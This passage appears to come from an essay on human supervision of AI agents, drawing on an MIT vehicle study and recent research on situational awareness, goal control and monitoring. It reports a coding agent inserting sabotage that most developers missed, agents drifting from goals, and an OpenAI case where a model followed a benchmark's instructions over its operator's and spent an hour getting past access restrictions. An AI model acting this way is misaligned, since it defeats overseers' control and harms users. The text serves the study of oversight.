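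People can also miss serious problems. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Time pressure

The MIT vehicles kept moving while the operator read a message or adjusted the goals, but many software agents can wait. In *Cocoa* (2024), people could run an agent's plan one step at a time, which let them "catch up" and check the results before continuing. A supervisor who can stop the work has less need to keep the whole situation in mind.

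The MIT response times are the finding least likely to matter for ordinary office work, where a reply 13 seconds later seldom makes a difference. They are more relevant to agents that control vehicles, spend money, or can make several irreversible changes in those seconds.

At the other extreme, OpenAI describes agents whose work may last hours, days or weeks. A supervisor of such an agent has plenty of time to answer a message but may forget instructions they gave days earlier. A 20-minute mission cannot show whether control over the goals helps supervisors remember, because their engagement with the goals could fade long before the agent finishes.

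### The number of agents

At MIT, one change to the goals redirected all four vehicles. Coding agents often run in separate sessions, each with its own instructions, so a supervisor who changes priorities may have to message every agent separately. A coordinating agent could pass a single instruction on to the others, but the supervisor would then have to check that it had done so correctly.

Awareness also becomes harder to maintain as one person supervises more systems. *FleetScape* (2026) used freeze probes to test people supervising fleets of up to 15 drones. Awareness of the drones' status was lower with larger fleets than with a fleet of five at all three of Endsley's levels, but awareness of mission progress showed no consistent trend. The study did not vary control over goals, so it does not show whether such control would offset the loss of awareness.

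AI agents can write text faster than a supervisor can read it, a difficulty that the MIT map did not have. Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while an average reader reads about five. Three such agents writing at once would produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person could read it. A supervisor therefore has to rely on summaries, regardless of who sets the agents' goals.

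Summaries are not always enough for people to understand the state of a task when they return to it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that 12 people used to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Some participants easily understood a task's state when they came back to it, but others struggled. One said that after missing the right moment, "it's hard for me to go back". These comments come from interviews, not from a test of awareness.

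### Trained operators and casual users

Clare trained the MIT participants before their missions, but many people who use AI agents have had no comparable training. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) found that when a language model guided people in simulated search and rescue, experts seemed to keep monitoring the environment, whereas novices relied more heavily on the guidance. The paper suggests that this reliance could reduce novices' awareness.

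Goal control might therefore help an experienced dispatcher more than someone booking a holiday, because the dispatcher knows which events should prompt a change of goal. But casual users have an advantage over the MIT operators, who received their goals as orders. Casual users usually set their own goals, so they already know what they want, and the difficulty is finding out whether the agent is doing it.

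### Whether a new instruction changes the behaviour

Every control-based explanation of the MIT awareness results assumes that the planner responds to the controls. Present-day AI agents respond less dependably than the planner. In the *Magentic-UI* study, participants changed parts of the plan while the agent was running, "with varying degrees of success". One participant complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

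Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured the problem with 165 web tasks. By default, a simulated user sent a new message after 60% of the number of steps an uninterrupted run had taken. When the message added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks. The published counts imply that it completed only 13% without the message, so the new instruction made a large difference. The remaining failures cannot all be attributed to changing the request midway, because the tasks were hard and no comparison group had the full request from the start. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

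A language model may fail to carry out an instruction correctly even when the wording is precise. He, Kim and colleagues took working plans for arithmetic problems, introduced one fault into each and told a language model exactly how to repair it. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the new plan gave the correct answer 84% of the time. A weighted planner may also miss the best plan, but it applies the supervisor's new weight exactly.

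An agent may also follow an instruction at first and depart from it later. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift from their original goal over long runs under adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents mostly held to their goal in a simulated trading task. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

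OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to block outside access.

The MIT planner could not have made this mistake, because nothing it processed during a mission could add a goal to its formula. An agent's input can include web pages, files and messages containing other people's instructions, which can conflict with the supervisor's. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and reports that training them on this helped.

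This matters for the display as well as the controls. The panel at MIT showed the priorities the planner was using, but a list of an agent's instructions shows only what the supervisor asked for. With "post only to Slack" on the screen, a supervisor would have had little reason to check GitHub. A more useful display would put the instructions beside a record of the agent's actions, such as the files it changed and the places it sent data. Developers seem to want this kind of oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Respondents reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had requested. Before giving agents more autonomy, more than half wanted limits on what the agent could do, a way to observe it and a way to reverse its changes.
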